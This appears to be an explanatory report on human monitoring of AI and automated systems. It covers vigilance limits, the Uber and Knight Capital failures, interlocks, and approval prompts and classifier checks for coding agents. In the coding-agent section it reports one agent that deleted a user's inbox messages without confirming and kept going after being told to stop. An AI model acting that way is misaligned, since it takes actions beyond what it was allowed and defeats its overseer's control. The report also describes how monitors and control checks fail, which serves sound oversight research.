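# Human monitoring of AI decisions: how well it prevents harm and environmental damage

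## What human monitoring of an AI system consists of

Human monitoring of an AI system, which researchers and lawyers usually call human oversight, means assigning people to watch what the system does and to correct it, halt it or escalate the problem before it causes harm. Hospitals monitor software that reads scans, employers monitor software that scores job applicants, and companies monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or an email account. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The monitor is the person who watches the system. Software can also pass, block or flag another system's actions, but that is an automated check, and a person still has to decide what to do when it flags something.

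*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong result is not performing oversight in this sense, because an organisation must give someone the job and train them for it. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to suspending the system and retraining it.

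The two activities form a loop. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist sees that the tool has marked a clean scan as a bleed, judges that the mistake could lead to needless treatment, decides to override it, rewrites the report and moves on to the next scan. Gaube and colleagues treat watching as signal detection, in which the monitor searches for cues that something is wrong among many signs that everything is normal. The cue has to exist and arrive in time, and the monitor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring can fail at any of these points, even when the monitor is doing their best.

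Under the framework, monitoring is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, regardless of how many hours people spend watching or how many decisions they sign off. The easiest form of success is a handover, in which a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. Catching wrong outputs while the system appears to be working is harder. Synergy, the framework's term for the person and the system together doing better than either would alone, is harder still, because the monitor must fix wrong outputs without causing new harm by overriding correct ones.

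### Before, during or after the action

A person can monitor an AI system's actions before, during or after they happen. Approval before action means the system waits for a person's consent, as when an AI assistant drafts an email but sends it only when its user clicks. Live supervision means the system acts on its own while a person watches and can take over, as a driver does when a car steers itself along a motorway. Review after the fact means a person examines what the system has already done, as when a bank's software refuses a customer a loan and the customer appeals to an employee.

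Much of the literature uses different terms for roughly the same thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places people "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they watch and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and look at aggregate performance. These terms don't fit perfectly, because the bank employee who hears an appeal works after the decision but looks at a single case.

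The choice of position limits which harms a monitor can prevent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" more narrowly than most writers do, for work done afterwards or at the policy level, mainly to detect and repair failures. On its account, any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through. A reviewer of finished work can prevent later harms if the findings lead to a change in the system, but can't prevent the harm under review. Repair is sometimes good enough, as with a wrongly refused loan, but not always. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), mentions a case in which officers arrest the wrong people because a system picked them out, then release them after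 a human assessment.

That seems to be a reason to involve people as early as possible, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue roughly this for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors and that nobody can list all its possible failures in advance, so somebody has to assess its actions while it runs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this is always possible. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to supervise. When a language model changes code in a complex system, even the system's developers often do not understand what the change will do, so watching it happen gives little protection. Both positions can be true, in which case some systems may need live judgement that people cannot provide.

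### Three layers

Monitors can be sorted by timing or by how much of the system they look at. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as the radiologist's correction did. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice that the scan tool is becoming less accurate and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer could order that retraining based on patient reports.

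Their hiring example shows why one layer of monitoring isn't enough. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Its transcripts are less accurate when the audio is poor, and even less accurate when English is not the applicant's first language, which can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees a garbled transcript can ignore the score and judge that applicant independently. But the manager can hardly tell from one low score whether the system is treating a whole group unfairly. A technician who compares scores across groups can see that, and can switch the module off. A compliance officer then judges whether the pattern amounts to discrimination. If all the firm's monitors reviewed only individual applicants, they could miss the pattern however attentive they were.

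People monitoring at different layers have to communicate with each other. A hiring manager who corrects bad scores without reporting them protects those applicants but leaves the technician unaware of the fault. Adding monitors can also reduce monitoring. Writing out the roles in the hiring case with the framework's template revealed a risk that two designated people would each leave the job to the other. The same template was also used for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. These exercises tested whether writing the plan down exposes gaps in it, and it did, but they did not measure whether harm decreased.

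### What a monitor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a monitor is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The monitor must have causal power, meaning an available action that changes the outcome. They must have epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the likely result of stepping in. They need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive and carry out their decisions. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. A shortage of time weakens these conditions, though time is not listed as a separate one. A person with seconds to react may not learn enough to choose well, and an override available for only a split second gives them almost no causal power.

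Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only appear to change anything, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the monitor's objections by default. One real case in the EDPS briefing is that of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

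In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators faulted the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did not adequately ensure that she kept watching the road. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019, employees had little incentive to check the notices. They could in theory have overridden wrong ones, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

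Several conditions for effective monitoring can fail at once. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers formally supervised every decision and had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, however, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to object, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

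According to Sterz and colleagues, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A monitor who lacks one of them therefore can't fairly be blamed for a failure. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may still use individual monitors as scapegoats for design faults.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and their definitions rely on words like "sufficient". This wording is defended as necessary because a factory robot and an admissions tool demand different things, but it leaves unclear how much power or knowledge is enough. The cases above make it very plausible that a missing condition can make the whole arrangement fail. But because EDPS chose cases where something had gone wrong, they provide little evidence of how often monitoring succeeds when all four conditions are present.

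### Automation bias

Even a well-placed and well-meaning monitor tends to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite visible evidence against it.

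In an experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students performed a simplified flight task on a computer, which included watching gauges and reporting positions on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

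Excessive trust in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it gave correct notice about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The same students also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those working without the aid. The aid was therefore useful on this task, but its advantage came from the events it handled correctly, and a monitor is needed for the events it gets wrong.

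These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency among experts as well as novices, particularly when other tasks compete for attention. It also found that simple practice does not remove complacency. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The wider evidence is more mixed. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught automated errors, and to evidence that training people on deliberately faulty outputs helps them recognise such faults later.

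### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in chemical plants and flight decks that develops more slowly than automation bias and comes from the operator's job itself. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This is mostly handling abnormal situations, which takes more skill than routine work, yet the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work.

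She described how operators lose several kinds of skill when they only monitor. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while one who has only watched for months may overshoot and set it oscillating. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades without use and is hard to gain from classroom teaching alone. Operators also need a sense of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it, but a monitor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so. The first generation of monitors could rely on skills they had learned as manual operators, but their successors lacked that experience.

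Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to confirm that a computer is deciding well when the company installed it because it decides better or faster than they do.

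Bainbridge's remedies were regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and she thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on training. She also described pure monitoring as very boring work that carries great responsibility. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up this concern, arguing that effective oversight is inseparable from work that meets the monitor's psychological needs.

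Bainbridge's paper is an argument with supporting studies, and some parts of it apply to AI better than others. The claim about lost practice applies well. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents in a position paper, citing what they call emerging evidence of fading skills and of approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The claim that monitoring is an impossible task depends more on circumstances. It applies fully where the system outperforms its monitor, but not where a person is checking whether an AI assistant's email is rude to a customer.

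### Two environmental questions

Harm from an AI system can include damage that its decisions do to air, water and land. Software that sets the chemical dose at a water-treatment works, or opens a discharge valve, can pollute a river if it makes a bad decision. A monitor who sees the proposed setting can refuse it, and the points above about power, knowledge, attention and motive apply here too.

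Running AI also affects the environment. The computers use electricity and often need water for cooling, and some of the power stations that supply them pollute. This impact is nearly the same whether the output is right or wrong, so a monitor who reads only outputs cannot detect it. Rejecting a poor answer and asking for another adds to it. The people who choose the model, decide how often to run it and buy the power can reduce the impact, but they need meter readings to do so. The definition from Gaube and colleagues refers to harms from a system's operations, which is broad enough to include this impact, but the goals they list for monitors are safety, health and fundamental rights. An organisation that wants someone to monitor its energy and water use has to assign that job separately.

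## How much time a person watching live has to step in

Live supervision prevents harm only if the monitor can finish stepping in before the harm becomes irreversible. Stepping in has four stages, because the monitor must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. The test is a sum:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

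The time available and the time needed to step in both start at the first sign of trouble, whether or not anyone is looking. The time needed includes the machine's own response, since a car keeps moving after somebody hits the brake. Averages are misleading. If a monitor usually needs two seconds but needs six one time in ten, and harm follows after five, the monitor will be too late one time in ten.

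The time a person has to step in can be seconds in a car, minutes in a trading system and weeks when a model's decisions slowly get worse. The time available can be calculated in the same way for a leaking pipeline and for an AI agent that exceeds its permissions.

### Seconds: the Uber crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's experimental software was driving a modified Volvo at about 44 mph at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The safety driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console.

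| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Class changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans a path around her | Looking down |
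| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that the woman was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

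Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The driver was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when it began. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limit. The software couldn't avoid it, so it sounded the alert and planned to slow down gently.

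The software alerted a driver 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a person to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, it had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later.

NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the point of impact, and the pedestrian would not have been where drivers normally look until then. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend could have stopped in time. Allowing for uncertainty about when the pedestrian first became noticeable, investigators estimated that a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and start responding.

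A person could have intervened in time in Tempe, but only by watching the road almost constantly. The driver was looking down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The details support the investigators' decision to fault Uber as well as the driver. Uber's spot checks of in-car video were infrequent, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. The driver in the crash had three weeks of training, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance. About five months before the crash, Uber had also moved from two people per car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. Uber had 254 safety drivers at the Tempe site alone, and a system that depended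 on all of them watching at every moment was likely to fail eventually.

Stepping in can itself cause a crash. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. These counts leave out crashes that safety drivers prevented, so they can't be used to judge how much good the drivers did overall.

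### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies even to people who are trying to watch, unlike the Tempe driver, who looked away. In 1943, Britain's Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built, in which participants spent two hours watching a projected line, like a clock hand, move in regular steps and looking for an occasional double jump. There were about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo, so with one step a second, only about one step in 150 was a double jump.

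*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. Under very demanding conditions, it could start within the first few minutes.

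The decline affects the intervention-time test in two ways, because people miss more signals and respond more slowly to the ones they catch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, describes an early study in which reaction times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption shortened them again, and a longer interruption shortened them more.

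Mackworth found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment, participants who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less in both detection and speed. These findings support rotating monitors and giving them feedback, and they make it hard to defend a safety case that relies on telling people to concentrate.

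People detect stronger and longer-lasting signals more reliably, but the benefit of extra duration levels off at about four seconds. They do worse when they can't predict when or where a signal will appear, and also when harmless events go past quickly. People who practise with frequent signals do better later, even if the signals have become rare, which is a reason to train monitors on many staged faults.

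The evidence is less clear for people watching several things at once. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Other experiments used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but participants missed a fair number of signals throughout, so monitoring can be steady and still poor.

#### Why detection falls

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Most of them use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons a person might miss a signal. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the person can tell a real signal from a harmless event. It is measured as the distance between the average evidence produced by signals and by non-signals, divided by the standard deviation. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a signal. When a person's criterion rises, they report fewer real signals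 and raise fewer false alarms, even though their sensitivity has not changed.

Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions, according to Klein and Feltmate. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused briefly, found that sensitivity fell. A 1970s review listed more than ten studies with no fall in sensitivity and several with one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* tries to reconcile the results by proposing that sensitivity really falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and fast events.

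A third explanation is that people stop looking for a while, or look without attending. They then report nothing, which lowers both hits and false alarms. This is statistically hard to distinguish from greater caution combined with lower sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, one recent study linked the decline to all three causes, but in later studies using the same method, only caution and lapses of attention reliably predicted it.

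What an organisation should do depends on why monitors fail to step in. If they have become too cautious about stopping the system, it can make unnecessary stops less disruptive and avoid punishing monitors for them. Uber did something closer to the opposite by expecting safety drivers to take over only if a collision was imminent. If monitors can't tell faults from normal operation, they need clearer signals. If they have stopped looking, better signals on the screen won't help much, but breaks or an audible alert might.

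Real monitoring differs from laboratory watches in ways that could make detection worse or better. Mackworth's participants saw 24 signals an hour, whereas a person monitoring a mature system may go for weeks without a serious fault, and people detect rarer signals less well. But a safety driver has a changing scene to look at and strong personal reasons to avoid a crash. The 10% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a car or a control room, though I expect the effect to be in the same direction.

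### Minutes: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order software ran for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

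The software took customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the market. Knight installed new code for a stock exchange programme that started that morning, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the function's old switch, which turned the function on in the missed server. That server then kept sending smaller orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

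From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Averaged over 45 minutes, that is about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene, and each stage of the test went wrong:

- **Noticing.** From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the faulty function. The market opened at 9:30, so they had nearly an hour and a half. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
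- **Understanding.** When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from.
- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. According to SEC, they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
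- **Acting.** Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The harm at Knight accumulated, unlike the harm in the Tempe crash, so there was no single moment when it became too late to step in. The final loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading. If positions had built up at an even rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of them. A person could have acted that quickly, provided they had the authority to disconnect before diagnosing the fault.

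A person watching the account could not have enforced its limit, which Knight had set at $2 million. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. At the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second, too fast for even a perfectly attentive person with a better screen to stop it. Software that blocked new orders could have enforced the limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but had not connected one to this account.

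Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The 97 emails look more damning in hindsight than they would have in a busy inbox, but an organisation that relies on a person to notice something has to make it stand out.

### Weeks: slow drift in a model's decisions

A model's accuracy can also decline gradually (model drift), for instance because the people or conditions it deals with have changed since its training. A monitor has weeks to respond but may need nearly all of that time to notice the decline, because no single decision looks unusual. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of drift to people who examine combined results over days or weeks, and suggest software that warns them when a key measure goes out of bounds.

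A reviewer can take a long time to notice that a model has become less accurate. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications a week and gets 2% of them wrong. Drift then raises the error rate to 3%, or ten extra wrong decisions a week. A reviewer who checks 50 randomly chosen decisions a week and recognises every error would find an average of one error a week before the drift and one and a half after it. The weekly count often varies by more than that through chance alone.

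To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the reviewer needs to check about 1,400 decisions. At 50 a week, that takes 28 weeks, during which the model makes about 280 extra mistakes. At 350 a week, it takes four weeks, and the model makes about 40 extra mistakes. The reviewer's skill and attention are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many decisions the lender pays someone to check each week.

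The deadline for stepping in also varies from person to person. A lender can reconsider a wrongly refused loan months later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. That loss can become irreversible within days, well before any statistical review could detect drift in the system's decisions.

### Robotaxis and remote assistants

Robotaxi companies still use people as a safeguard, but some of those people no longer sit in the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Waymo runs cars without employees on board. When one of its cars meets a confusing situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who can answer or suggest a path while the car's software keeps driving.

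Monitoring jobs that sound similar can leave a person very different amounts of time to step in. A monitor in the car can see the road continuously and might notice a hazard within the 2 to 4 seconds available in Tempe. A monitor in the passenger seat loses some of that advantage because they can't steer or brake as readily as a driver whose hands and feet are already at the controls. A monitor who can only request a stop also depends on how quickly and safely the software carries it out.

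A remote assistant can't realistically intervene in time in an emergency. The car first has to detect that it needs help and send a request, and then an assistant who was doing something else has to look at the video and understand the situation. The Tempe driver was already in the car, but looked up one second before impact and still had too little time. Remote assistance can work when a car has stopped safely behind a blocked lane and can wait for an answer. It offers no protection when the software is confidently wrong, as Uber's was for most of the final five seconds, because the car then doesn't request help.

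The number of cars per assistant is by itself a poor measure of crash safety, because even an assistant watching only one car would be too slow to help when a pedestrian steps into the road. One assistant may be enough for many cars if every car can wait safely. A company's safety case needs to show that its cars can handle the first several seconds of any emergency without help.

### Assuming that nobody acts

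When nuclear engineers analyse whether a reactor would stay safe after a fault, they commonly assume that operators do nothing useful for a set period, often 30 minutes. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe until then. The period varies between countries and with the action required, since pressing a button in the control room takes less time than sending someone to turn a valve by hand.

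Operators may act sooner, but the safety analysis does not rely on this, so the plant does not depend on someone making a correct diagnosis in the first confused minutes. This protects against hasty actions as well as slow ones, because operators who know that the plant is stable have less reason to act before they understand the fault.

Knight Capital, by contrast, relied on people during the first 45 minutes and had no automatic system to hold its position steady while they investigated. Under a 30-minute rule, Knight would have had to show before trading that a fault in its order software could run for half an hour without ruinous losses. The software would have failed that analysis, and the obvious remedy would have been an automatic limit on orders.

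The rule is costly, since a company has to build and maintain automatic protection for every fault it wants the system to handle without human help. Engineers also have to define a safe state. For a reactor, that usually means shutting down the chain reaction and continuing to cool the fuel. A trading system can stop sending orders, though this may leave the company holding positions it doesn't want. A car on a fast road has no such simple option, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

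### Slowing the system, making actions reversible or fitting an interlock

When a person doesn't have enough time to step in, a designer can give them more by slowing the system down. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it cut its cars' maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car would take about 6.6 seconds to cover the 243 feet between the bend and the point of impact in Tempe, compared with 3.9 seconds in the crash, and would stop in about a third of the distance. Uber also put a second person back in the car. The drawback was much narrower testing, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh.

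Making actions reversible gives people more time to step in. A lender, for example, could record enough about each refusal to reopen it, or delay borderline refusals for a few days. This works well for administrative decisions, but hardly at all for a car or for trades that other firms have already relied on. It also helps only if someone eventually checks the decisions, because a mistake that nobody finds affects the person just as an irreversible one would.

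An interlock stops a process automatically when it crosses a limit, so no person has to react in time. The Volvo in Tempe came with a similar safeguard, a factory-fitted automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had switched it off while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

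Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the British research centre Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Braking began only about 0.4 seconds before the real driver looked up, but that was enough because the system could brake without the time a person needs to understand the situation and decide what to do.

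The main argument against interlocks is that they also stop operations that were going well. Uber used the one-second pause for this reason, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can be hit from behind. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from the company itself and covers only driving at 25 mph or less.

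Interlocks also depend on the limits people set. A cap on Knight's total position would have worked without identifying the faulty server, because too large a position is dangerous whatever caused it. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking an adequate check that compared the orders leaving the software with those that had entered it. Slow drift is much harder to catch this way, because each decision stays within normal bounds and the fault appears only in the average. Somebody also has to decide who may switch an interlock off. Uber had a sensible technical reason for disabling Volvo's automatic braking, but it did not replace all of that system's functions, which left the safety driver as the only protection where those functions were missing.

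## Approving an AI agent's actions before they happen

Requiring approval before an AI agent acts removes the time limit that causes many people to fail when they monitor a system live. The software waits for an answer, so a person who takes ten minutes protects as well as one who takes two seconds. But the person still has to recognise a harmful action from what the screen shows, and keep paying attention even after a hundred requests.

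Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer. They have the developer's access to files and accounts, so one wrong command can delete months of work or send a password to a stranger.

### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program called the harness, which carries out actions on the computer. The developer opens the agent in a project folder and describes a task. The model then writes a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness checks the request against its rules, then carries it out, blocks it or shows the developer an approval prompt. It passes the result back to the model, which writes the next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a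 single session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

The harness has to enforce the rules because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

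Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers most of the usual options. In its Manual mode, the harness prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A developer can add an allow rule to let matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule to force a prompt, or a deny rule to block them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can also change the mode:

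- **acceptEdits** lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the project folder without asking.
- **plan** lets the agent read and explore, but normally blocks edits until the developer approves a written plan.
- **bypassPermissions** removes almost all prompts, though deny rules still apply.
- **auto** gives most of the developer's decisions to an automated check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that lets the agent read and search files without approval. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the developer can review and reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a second language model, the classifier. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks a request, it reconsiders with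 step-by-step reasoning and may allow it.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward approval. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they could contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the agent, which usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the developer for approval.

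Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and has since done the same on its other plans. For many users, most approvals before an agent acts now come from software.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares people with the automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

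The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

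A cautious company might want both, requiring a person's approval for whatever the check lets through. In this sample, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

That is less than their separate detection rates would imply. If people and the check failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only six (5%). They caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, nearly three times that rate. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large if each session counts as a separate trial.

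This is probably because the tester and the classifier assessed the same line of text, so a command that looked routine could get past both. A second reviewer adds most when they know something the first doesn't, and real developers often do, because they know what they meant to ask for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in earlier tests, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The project's owner could easily correct that mistake, but a hired tester has much less information about what the user intended. The 0.6 points may therefore understate what an attentive owner would add.

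#### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The check's blocking rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

But fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Breaks and shorter sessions might bring a tired reviewer back to rejecting 17% of them, which would still be a very poor safeguard.

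#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and benefits if users accept auto mode. It also advertises that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise.

The testers had no project of their own at stake, and a developer would probably read a command more carefully if it targeted their own live database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. It is hard to know which effect was larger, but either would have to be enormous to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

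A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The tester study gives no false alarm rate for either side. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, which is low enough to be practical. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

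Anthropic supports its case with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. A language model also graded the harm.

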